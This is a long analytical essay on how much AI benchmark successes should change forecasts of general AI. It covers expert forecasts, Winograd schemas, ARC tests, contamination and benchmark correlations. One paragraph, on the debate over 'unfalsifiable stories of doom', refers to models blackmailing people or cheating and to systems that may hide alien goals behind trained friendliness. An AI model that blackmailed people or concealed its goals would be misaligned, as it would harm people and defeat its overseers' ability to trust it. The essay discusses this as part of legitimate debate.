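Yudkowsky's essay also describes a conference panel at which most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Two of them gave tentative answers. The answers were a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. At the time, systems scored 50% or 60%, and within months one had reached about 70%.

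Yudkowsky thought that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out much smaller achievements for the next two years. When speakers hesitated to do so, he took this as a sign that their confidence didn't come from any model of progress. He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, in which some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. Others, asked the same about every *task*, gave 44 years. Forecasts that depend this much on the wording of the question are a poor reason to ignore new evidence.

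Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. These cases show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked cases where the experts were wrong. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

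In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, Mowshowitz agrees with Yudkowsky's main thesis but calls his verdict on the panel unfair. To name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do, the panelists had to search through everything it might fail to do and guess what the questioner meant by "impressive" and "very confident". Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have set a team to work on whatever they named. Mowshowitz thinks silence and tentative answers were the proper response to a hard question.

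Mowshowitz also denies that a long-range forecast has to rest on a short-range one. Someone might expect machine learning to master many tasks and still lack something that AGI requires. On that view, a new feat mainly shows that the task was easier than people thought. Even then, Mowshowitz says only that "perhaps we shouldn't update much", which leaves room for a small update.

Mowshowitz is right about the silence, since people who must answer on the spot in front of colleagues may hesitate for many reasons. The question is more revealing when people have a week to answer it in writing. It also helps to reverse it and ask which results in the next two years would raise their forecast, and by how much. Christiano gave this kind of answer for the olympiad medal. Someone who can't name a single result after a week has a policy of dismissing every result, whether or not they would describe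 it that way.

### Forecasters who are nearly always right

If most announced breakthroughs have little effect, a forecaster who dismisses all of them will have an excellent record. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about such people in 2022, and Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong*. One of Alexander's characters is a security guard at a pillow shop who decides that every noise is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. Another is a futurist who answers every claim that a new technology will change the world with "No it won't".

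Alexander also worries about the people who listen to such experts. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen might consult several of them, hear the same answer from each, and become 99.999% sure. But if all the experts were following the same rule, their answers added no information. Likewise, a critic who would have called *any* benchmark result meaningless gives listeners no evidence by calling this one meaningless, because the verdict would have been the same whether or not the result was meaningful.

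Mowshowitz objects that the futurist would not have the best record if someone kept score, because his first exception would ruin it. That depends on the scoring rule. Suppose there are ten announcements and one turns out to be real. The futurist gives each a probability of zero. A more careful forecaster, who can't tell them apart either, gives each 10%. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the announcement is real and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. The futurist scores 1.00 and the careful forecaster 0.90. Under a logarithmic rule, the futurist's penalty is infinite, because he gave zero probability to something that happened.

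So the futurist loses, but only narrowly under the Brier score, and he is ahead until the exception comes. If the exception is the last of the ten announcements, he has a perfect score after nine, while his rival already has a penalty of 0.09. This helps explain why, in another of Alexander's stories, a queen keeps promoting the advisers who always tell her the volcano is not erupting.

Mowshowitz imagines the best forecaster keeping the rock on her desk as a reminder not to get overexcited, and he points out that a real guard would react to the sound of things being smashed. Under Bayes' rule, the reminder should lower the odds she assigns before seeing the result. If one noise in a thousand comes from robbers, the guard should start at odds of 1 to 999 that robbers caused a noise. If breaking glass is a thousand times more likely when there are robbers, hearing it should immediately bring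 him to about even odds, even though he began as an extreme sceptic.

Mowshowitz also defends people who ignore warnings that are nearly always false. If a hurricane warning is right only 2% of the time, a port may do better to let its ships sail. He is defending the decision not to act, and someone who makes that decision can still believe that the warning raised the chance of a hurricane from, say, 0.1% to 2%.

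### Milestones that stopped impressing people

In a later essay, *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Alexander lists achievements that people expected would prove machines intelligent, but that impressed few once machines managed them. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine able to pass for human in conversation could think. Later proposals included beating people at chess, solving Winograd schemas, making art and finding new mathematical proofs. After each success, people looked at how the machine had done it and decided it was only search, statistics or a remix of human work.

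Alexander gives three explanations. Imitating intelligence may be easier than people expected, people may be too proud to call a machine intelligent, or intelligence may always look like a collection of unintelligent parts once someone sees how it works. He accepts all three to some extent. A single advance often looks to him like a mere trick, but the whole series looks more like people raising the standard after each success. This pattern would be expected if each success is weak evidence and observers always treat it as no evidence.

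But the list is less damaging to sceptics than it first appears. Most of the milestones concerned whether machines are *intelligent*, and someone can decide that chess doesn't require intelligence without forecasting anything about jobs or science. Alexander also names few of the people who proposed the milestones. If one group proposed chess and another proposed poetry, the standard rises over the decades even if nobody changes their mind. And he concedes that people were right not to conclude that researchers had solved intelligence with ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

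*Summits and Goalposts* offers a way to tell a fair change of standard from an evasive one, based on the work of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who asked what people do when evidence goes against their theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth kept adding corrections that explained old observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and an observer found Neptune there. By this reasoning, Chollet and his colleagues may fairly build a new ARC test after systems pass the old one, because they say beforehand what the new test is for and let anyone try it. Commentators who only explain afterwards why a pass didn't count are closer to the astronomers who kept adding corrections.

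The speed at which AI systems caught up with each new ARC test is also evidence. According to the essay, the best systems scored about 5% on the first version in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. The second version appeared in early 2025, and leading systems took about a year to approach human level. The third appeared in March 2026, and Astra came close to a perfect score in one set-up that September. The tests therefore lasted roughly five years, one year and six months, respectively. Part of this acceleration probably came from companies working harder on ARC once it was famous. Still, someone who dismissed each result as "only ARC" would not have noticed the acceleration or tried to explain it.

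### What sceptics say

Critics of benchmark enthusiasm usually don't dismiss every result. Gary Marcus, one of the most persistent, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. He calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a real advance and says that Mythos is very good at coding compared with earlier models. But he questions how much the result shows, because METR's headline figure requires success on only half of the tasks, and all of the tasks are in software. Much of the improvement may also come from tools around the model, which may not help with work whose answers can't be formally checked.

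Marcus also predicts that Mythos will score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid online work an AI system can complete. He would have no reason to make this prediction if he thought that no benchmark could be evidence. He points out that Mythos is close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that combines many benchmarks. If a score near the trend is evidence against a leap, then by the symmetry argument a future score far above it would have to count as evidence for one.

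*The "Length" of "Horizons"*, another criticism of METR's measure, questions whether working time is a sensible unit for every kind of difficulty. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war are both hard, but their difficulty can't be compared in hours. The author still accepts that the measure may help to track progress towards some particular abilities, which is a reason to update slightly on its results rather than dismiss them.

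Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus come closest to dismissing every result in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). For most of the article, they argue that benchmark success is "not sufficient evidence" of general intelligence, so it could still be some evidence. They also say that general intelligence would presumably produce strong benchmark scores. If so, a generally intelligent system would almost certainly pass, while other systems sometimes fail, so the likelihood ratio for a pass must be above 1.

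Elsewhere they go further and say that similar behaviour alone "provides no insight" into whether the processes behind it support general intelligence. In one of their examples, pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason abstractly. This test has a ratio near 1, since animals with and without abstract reasoning can both pass it.

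But the article also uses behaviour to show that language models differ from people. When people and models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often matched. Where the evidence was mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. If this difference is evidence that the underlying processes differ, a model that withheld judgement in the same cases as people would be some evidence that the processes are alike. Its examples support the more modest claim that matching final answers are weak evidence of similar processes, and that researchers should look for tasks on which different processes lead to different behaviour.

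People who dismiss every benchmark result also point to economic evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a 2025 report found that only a minority of firms had gained meaningful returns from AI. The argument against blanket dismissal starts from the claim that people who ignore benchmarks have no early evidence, and these findings are the best reply to that claim. Sales and staffing figures are also harder to inflate than test scores.

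Economic evidence arrives late. A system has no effect on these figures until it is good enough for someone to pay for, and firms then need time to reorganise their work around it. Returns that firms reported in 2025 reflect systems they had bought by then, and Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast. Economic evidence is also indirect, since a firm's profit from a chatbot isn't the same thing as automated bookkeeping. Anyone who counts that profit as evidence has accepted indirect evidence, and would need a special reason to give a test of bookkeeping a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

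If companies hide their failures, as in the quiet withdrawal that Tao described, a reader without time to investigate may sensibly ignore their announcements altogether. I think this is the strongest argument for dismissing every result, but it applies only to results that companies select. It gives no reason to ignore a test that an outside body runs on every leading model and reports in full.

A sceptic can accept this whole argument and still say that the likelihood ratios are barely above 1. That position is consistent, because the argument shows only that dismissing every result is a mistaken policy and leaves open how informative any given benchmark is. The exact ratio matters, however. Doubling the odds takes eight independent results if each has a ratio of 1.1, but 70 if each has a ratio of 1.01, in which case a forecaster might as well ignore them. Someone who prefers 1.01 to 1.1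 therefore has to defend that choice by examining particular tests, which blanket dismissal was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The same mistake among believers

Enthusiasts can also hold views that no result could weaken. They may credit the model when it scores well and blame the harness when it scores badly. The harness is sometimes to blame, as OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But someone who always reasons this way can only raise their forecast, which violates conservation of expected evidence just as only lowering it would. Taking developers at their word makes this worse. *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes a write-up of Claude Mythos for mostly repeating Anthropic's own claims.

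People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe face a similar charge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of holding a theory that fits every observation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by current methods will have alien goals and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Millions of people use AI systems every day and hardly ever catch one plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour isn't much evidence, since companies train their systems to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues call a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They have a stake in the dispute, because they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

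The charge is partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which models blackmailed people or cheated as support for their theory, so by the symmetry argument they have to count good behaviour against it, though not necessarily equally. If training makes a system act friendly whatever its goals are, friendly behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while blackmail could be much more informative. "Not very much evidence" from each conversation could still add up over millions of them, unless training explains nearly all the friendliness, in which case later conversations add almost nothing to the first. To settle this, the two sides would have to agree, before anyone ran the test, on a situation in which a system with alien goals would act differently from a friendly one despite the training.

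## Tests that turned out easier than they looked

Nobody knows beforehand how hard a task will be for a machine, so experts guess, and they greatly overestimate the difficulty of some tasks. As AI improves, it succeeds at those tasks before the ones they judged correctly. The first impressive successes are therefore biased toward tasks that were easier than they looked, which is a good reason to discount them more than later ones.

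In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be the ones most likely to claim on it. He argues that if someone got a computer to do something impressive in 1974, the task must have had a shortcut, because the AI of 1974 wasn't that good. A shortcut here is a way of passing a test that doesn't carry over to the tasks the test stands for.

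Suppose experts rate each of ten tasks at a difficulty of 50, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the easiest of the ten has a true difficulty of about 35. Someone who sees a machine do that task and concludes that AI has reached level 50 overestimates it by about 15 points. The bias shrinks as machines succeed at more of the tasks, and the ratings are roughly right after about half of them. The last task requires a level of about 65, so someone who discounts the tenth success as heavily as the first underestimates AI.

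### Two causes of a success

A system can pass a hard test because it has more general ability than people thought, or because the test has a cheap solution. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has the general ability and, independently, a 30% chance that it has found a cheap solution. Either is enough for a pass, and a system with neither fails. In 100 such cases we would expect:

| | Cheap solution | No cheap solution |
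|---|---|---|
| General ability | 6 passes | 14 passes |
| No general ability | 24 passes | 56 failures |

The system has general ability in 20 of the 44 passes, so a pass raises the probability of general ability from 20% to 45%. It also raises the probability that the test has a shortcut from 30% to 68%.

If an examiner discovers that the system had a shortcut, only the 30 cases in the first column remain. The system has general ability in six of them, so the probability of general ability falls back to 20%, as the bookkeeping forecast did when an audit confirmed the leak. Statisticians call this "explaining away", because knowing that one cause was present gives us less reason to believe in the other. If the examiner can rule out a shortcut, only the 14 cases at the top right remain, and the system certainly has general ability.

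Real examiners miss some shortcuts. If an examiner would find an existing shortcut four times out of five, finding none raises the probability of general ability to 76%. For the first success in a field, adverse selection might raise the chance that a shortcut exists from 30% to 60%, and a pass would then raise the probability of general ability only to 29%.

### Chess and Go

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, contrasts this expectation with how the best chess programs came to work. They search a tree of each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. Chess suits this method because both players see the whole position and the rules fix every legal move. People had also done the hardest part by thinking of representing the game as a tree.

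When Deep Blue won in 1997, anyone who looked at its method could see a way to win at chess without general ability. In the two-cause model, this discovery brings the probability of general ability back to about what it was before the win. That fits Yudkowsky's view that people learned mostly about chess from the match.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers never believed chess or Go to be essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people play them badly and are no less intelligent for it. But at least one prominent thinker, Hofstadter, did expect chess to need general intelligence. People easily forget such expectations after a machine has succeeded.

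Some people had predicted that machines would master Go only shortly before AGI. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016, Yudkowsky read the paper on its design to see whether Go had merely turned out to be easy. AlphaGo's methods were fairly general, so he concluded that existing techniques would probably go further than he had expected. He also lowered his opinion of the human brain, because if people had a powerful general learning ability that was hard to copy, it should have given them an advantage at Go.

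AlphaGo could only play Go. Its success was evidence about what researchers might do with the same methods elsewhere, and later work supports Yudkowsky's reading. AlphaGo combined self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, with reinforcement learning, in which it adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards. Kocijan and colleagues say this combination greatly influenced AI research and helped make progress possible in Diplomacy, a game of negotiation. But Roitblat points out that Go has the same convenient features as chess. Success at Go is therefore weaker evidence about problems where nobody can state the possible moves or recognise a solution.

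Yudkowsky did not use AlphaGo to predict when AGI would arrive. He wrote that we would need statistics from a thousand Earths to learn how reliably a win at Go precedes AGI.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to.

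The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" succeeds half the time. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast is a bad example, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The organisers of the first Winograd Schema Challenge expected a winner's technology to improve machine translation and to support planning, diagnosis and the understanding of stories (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*). A system needed at least 90% to win. Six systems entered in 2016, and the best scored 58%. Quartz wrote that computers "still have less common sense than a toddler".

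Several researchers had warned the organisers that passing the test might be only weak evidence of common sense. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who had expected too much of chess, wrote to Ernest Davis, one of its creators, that the test would attract clever brute-force techniques that solved the puzzles without any understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably build a system that passed. Craig Boutilier asked whether the organisers would really consider a system intelligent if it passed.

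The panelist who told Yudkowsky that no system would reach 80% or 90% within two years seems to have been right. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the forecast had a year left, and the best 2018 result that Kocijan and colleagues list for the standard set of 273 sentences is 63.7%. The quick jump to 70% after the panel may also have been less impressive than it sounded. The only 2017 system that Kocijan and colleagues list at 70% got that score on a modified version of the test, and researchers usually picked the sentences for such versions by hand. Another system from the same group scored 52.8% on the full set.

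Then the scores rose quickly. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, who was a graduate student as Hovy had predicted, reached 72.5% with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. A common method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the version that the model rates as more probable. By November another team had reached 90.1%, close to the 92% to 96% that people score in most studies. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 88.3% without special training on schemas.

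### The dispute over how the models did it

One suspicion was contamination, since the schemas had been on the web for years. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large collection of training text contains 58.2% of them and another contains about 30%.

But a copy of a schema usually doesn't include the answer. The sentence "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" doesn't specify who was heavy. Reading that Tom couldn't lift Melissa because *she* was so heavy would help more, since "she" must mean Melissa. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*. Models did up to ten percentage points better on items that resembled sentences in their training text, but exact copies gave them no clear advantage. The stronger of the two models still got 86% right on schemas for which the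 researchers found no similar sentence, though there were only 21 of these.

Later checks used WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its own language models, flags 6% of WinoGrande as similar to text in the training data and estimates that this gave the models no advantage. Leaked answers therefore explain little of the models' success. Learning from similar sentences explains more of it, though people also learn this way.

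Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, suspected other shortcuts. They cut sentences down until they made no sense, for example to "because it is too large", and asked a model what "it" was. The model was right 65% of the time on the original schemas, compared with 50% for guessing. Some items must therefore contain clues that don't depend on understanding the sentence.

They also gave credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered its score from 89.7% to 79.4%. This drop is less damaging than it looks. The model made 28 mistakes across 136 pairs, each in a different pair. In those 28 pairs it chose the same noun both times, so it did not change its answer with the word that determined the correct one. In the other 108 it changed its answer correctly, which no rule based on word order could do.

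Their strongest result came from models without special training on such problems. On WinoGrande, none of these models did as well as random guessing, which would get 25% of the pairs right. They concluded that the apparent common sense came mostly from training for the test. On the original schemas, however, the best of the same models got 58% of the pairs right, and still got 55% without the items that word association could solve. They did not test GPT-3.

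Gevers and colleagues paraphrased WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came at the end, and all ten models in their main comparison scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with understanding, because the researchers also changed how they scored the answers, and the three annotators who checked 100 of the new sentences unanimously accepted only 85. Still, a system with solid common sense shouldn't lose so much when someone rearranges a sentence.

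Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. Its creators had assumed that a machine would have to solve the sentences the way they imagined people do. The schemas also covered little of common sense, with nothing on ethical choices and almost nothing on practical crafts.

They were right about the test, but the result was better evidence about language models than about common sense. GPT-3's developers had not built it to interpret pronouns, and the general language models that won olympiad gold in 2025 came from the same line of research. The test was easier than it looked and the method was more general than people thought, a combination the two-cause model allows. Someone who dismissed the result in 2019 because interpreting pronouns doesn't require common sense would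 have missed how general the method was, though that is much easier to see now.

### Whether success can reveal its cause

Roitblat objects to any inference from a test result to general intelligence. The reasoning he has in mind goes like this:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. The system passed the test.
3. Therefore it has general intelligence.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the system may have passed the test for another reason. Roitblat gives the example that you can't tell who took the cookies just because they are missing.

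The argument becomes valid if the first premise is that *only* a system with general intelligence can pass. Levesque tried to make a premise of this kind true for common sense through his rules for writing schemas. The dispute over the models' methods shows how hard such a premise is to establish.

A probabilistic argument needs only a likelihood ratio above 1. Suppose each of four children takes the cookies on 5% of days, and no two take them on the same day. When the cookies are missing, the probability that a particular child took them rises from 5% to 25%. That isn't enough to identify the culprit, but further evidence, such as crumbs on a child's sleeve, could be.

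Roitblat's objection refutes the view that passing a benchmark proves general competence, but he goes too far when he calls benchmarks "of no value" for inferring the cause of a success. That would be true only if a system were exactly as likely to pass without general competence as with it. He also wants researchers to design careful experiments to test whether a competence is general, and they too would be inferring a cause from its effects.

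### What to inspect after a success

The method is the first thing to examine, especially how much of the work people did. One Winograd program from 2019 solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. It solved fewer than half when software did the translating, so the higher score mostly reflected the human work. A method that handles many tasks without such help, as GPT-3 did, is less likely to have solved any one of them through a shortcut.

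The more people try to pass a test, the more likely one of them is to find a shortcut. More attempts also raise the best score that can be expected by chance. If ten programs guess at random on the 273 Winograd sentences, the chance that the best of them scores above 55% is more than one in three. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the developers had never tried to pass that test, though outsiders often have only the developers' word for this.

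New questions can expose solutions that work only on the published ones. Most of the systems in the 2016 contest contained only the knowledge needed for the published questions, and they did no better than chance on the new ones. To guard against other problems, Morgenstern and colleagues required winners to explain their methods and reserved the right to rerun a winning program at an undisclosed time if it had used the internet. But new questions of the same kind can't reveal a shortcut that works on all questions of that kind, such as word association.

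Small changes to the items can show whether a system relied on a shortcut. An examiner can swap two names, reword a sentence or change a single word so that the correct answer reverses. She should also give the altered items to people, because a drop in a model's score means little if people find the new versions confusing too. A system that falls from 90% to 50% on a two-choice test was probably using a shortcut throughout, while one that falls to 80% may have used a shortcut for some items and real ability for others.

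### When it is fair to change the criterion

Yudkowsky thinks people who complain about rising standards for AI overlook adverse selection. If the first tasks machines master tend to be the ones people overestimated as signs of intelligence, then people *should* often decide afterwards that a task was a poor sign of it.

A critic can legitimately conclude that a test was easier than it looked after a system passes it, but two conditions are needed to keep critics from dismissing any success this way. The critic has to identify the shortcut and give evidence that the system used it or something like it. The critic also has to name a new test before anyone knows the result, and accept that passing it would count.

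WinoGrande met both conditions. It pointed to word associations that let models solve schemas without common sense, and it introduced a test built from crowdsourced problems, using software to filter out items with such clues. At publication, humans scored 94% on the new test and the best model scored 79.1%. Models passed 91% within about two years. Anyone who had accepted WinoGrande as the better test then had to raise their estimate of the models' common sense or find a specific fault in the new test too. Kocijan and colleagues did find faults, including many items that word association could still solve.

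Their own proposal for what should come next only partly meets the second condition. They suggested that systems might read a long document and answer questions about it in their own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They described the kind of success that would impress them but not how well a system would have to do.

It also matters who raised an objection and when. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers, but the organisers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Models later solved the schemas but often failed to pick the correct explanation. Ortiz could cite this failure without changing his standard, but someone who had accepted the original test could not.

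Roitblat sees what others call moving the goalposts as recognizing that a machine can solve a problem without general intelligence. He can't fairly be accused of moving them himself, because he holds that no set of benchmarks could ever demonstrate general intelligence. He suggests that people could have labeled the possible patterns in the first ARC puzzles in advance, so that the system only had to look up the answer. But he gives no evidence that any developer did this, so his alternative explanation doesn't meet the first condition.

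Someone may have good reasons to keep changing their criterion. But if chess, working out what pronouns refer to and other tasks all needed less general ability than they thought, they probably also overestimate how much ability other tasks need, including some that people do for a living. When a system passes a test without much general ability, that is a reason to lower one's estimate of the system, but it can also be a reason to expect machines to do certain jobs sooner.

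## What success on one test says about harder, similar ones

A machine may solve puzzles from the first version of ARC in a way that doesn't help with the second version. When a system passes a test, people often expect it to pass harder tests of the same kind before long, and they judge which tests are of the same kind by what the tasks would demand of a person. People need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes for one from the second, so the second version looks to us like the first with more steps.

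### Tasks that look alike

The games of ARC-AGI-3 all use the same grid of coloured cells and the same few controls. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that before the launch, researchers built harnesses with three of the games in mind, and ARC Prize then tried them on other games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one new game, but on another new game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

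A task's resemblance to a familiar one can mislead AI systems too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both models kept interpreting unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and then chose moves that suited those games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis covered 160 recordings and that both models scored below 1%.

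*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC tests, cites a finding that the difficulty of tasks for people does not correlate with their difficulty for AI systems. Where this is true, knowing that people find a test harder doesn't help predict when an AI system will pass it. But it isn't true of all tasks. AI systems fail more often at software tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizons rely on that pattern.

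In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they think current systems can reliably learn a kind of task if their training data covers the necessary knowledge and something can check the answers exactly. These conditions are a better guide to how similar two tasks are for AI than how alike they look to us. By this standard, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming are similar, while two office jobs that look alike may be very different if a computer can check the answers in only one of them.

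### How scores go together

The most direct way to find out whether success on one test predicts success on another is to compare many systems on many tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) did this using a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Excluding models and benchmarks with too few scores left twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. His main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

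Eight of the benchmarks test areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid professional work or jobs that require using software tools in several steps. These four are GDPval, Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks) and two tests of conversational agents.

Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation. The average was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks always rank the models in the same order. If scores follow a bell curve, a model above the median on one test then has a 79% chance of being above the median on another, compared with 21% for a model below the median on the first. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.8, so a single test gives a good deal of evidence about how a model will do on another.

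Zhu then used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, called factors, plus a part specific to that benchmark. Psychologists developed the method after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They called what the tests had in common the general factor. When Zhu fitted three factors to the AI scores, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Only one factor was needed under the rule he had set beforehand, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than it would in random data.

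A model's release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in this general factor (R² = 0.505). Newer models have better data and training methods, so they do better at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold he had set, and he reported the prediction as failed. His margin of error runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

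The effect of date matters when someone compares models from the same season. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with release date. Among models released on the same day, their correlation would be

(0.79 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.59

and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.8 to about 2.3. Part of what looks like one ability predicting another is just that both kinds of score have risen over time.

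The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, while three factors explained 81%, with a clear improvement on three of the four economic benchmarks. Using several factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the advantage was not specific to economic ones. It held with linear methods, which predicted best, but the average predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

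A general index of ability predicts most of how a model will do on a benchmark of office work, and knowing the model's particular strengths adds a little. Zhu's test was somewhat lenient, because he hid only one of the four economic benchmarks at a time and used the other three to help predict it. Hiding all four at once would have been closer to the position of someone forecasting a new kind of work.

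### Why a correlation may not reach a new task

Correlations among existing benchmarks don't show whether success on them predicts success on a task that no system has done. If every system scores zero on that task, the scores don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. Similarly, swimmers who are fast over 50 metres are usually fast over 100, but nobody could work out from their times how many of them would be able to swim the English Channel.

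A correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Subtracting 80 points from every model's score on one test would leave its correlation with other tests unchanged. Two tests can therefore rank models in the same order even if the best model gets 95% on one and 15% on the other. Forecasts are mostly about the level of performance, because a customer wants to know whether a system can do the job.

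People also make the opposite mistake. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that language models scored above 90% in many categories of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, but below 20% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. It concludes that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal challenges". But the gap shows only that ARC-AGI-2 was harder for the models. The two abilities could still be related, since the models with the most knowledge could also have been the best at the puzzles.

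All twelve of Zhu's benchmarks use tasks that somebody could write down, give to hundreds of models and mark. A job such as calming an angry supplier over several weeks has none of these properties. Whatever makes such work difficult may hardly vary across existing benchmarks, in which case factor analysis can't find it.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Levels become easier to compare if every model and every benchmark has a place on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one for Epoch AI. They assume that

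score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large if the questions are all about equally hard, because scores then shoot up as soon as models reach that level.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a chain of other models with tests in common. The scale needs a fixed point, so they gave WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0. On this scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

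A single number can't describe a model completely. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that each company had concentrated on different skills. Knowing what a developer has been working on may therefore help predict whether its model will pass a harder test.

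The formula also shows why the first scores on a hard test are a poor guide to how long it will last. If the best model scores 5%, α × (C − D) must be about −2.9, but the slope, α, is still unknown. If the slope is 1, the model is 2.9 units short of scoring 50%, which is more than five years of progress at the recent rate. If the slope is 6, it is half a unit short, or about eleven months. We can't tell these cases apart until scores begin to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

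### The three ARC tests

When the makers of a test replace it with a harder version, we can see how much of the earlier success carries over. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3% on the second test, while people averaged 60%.

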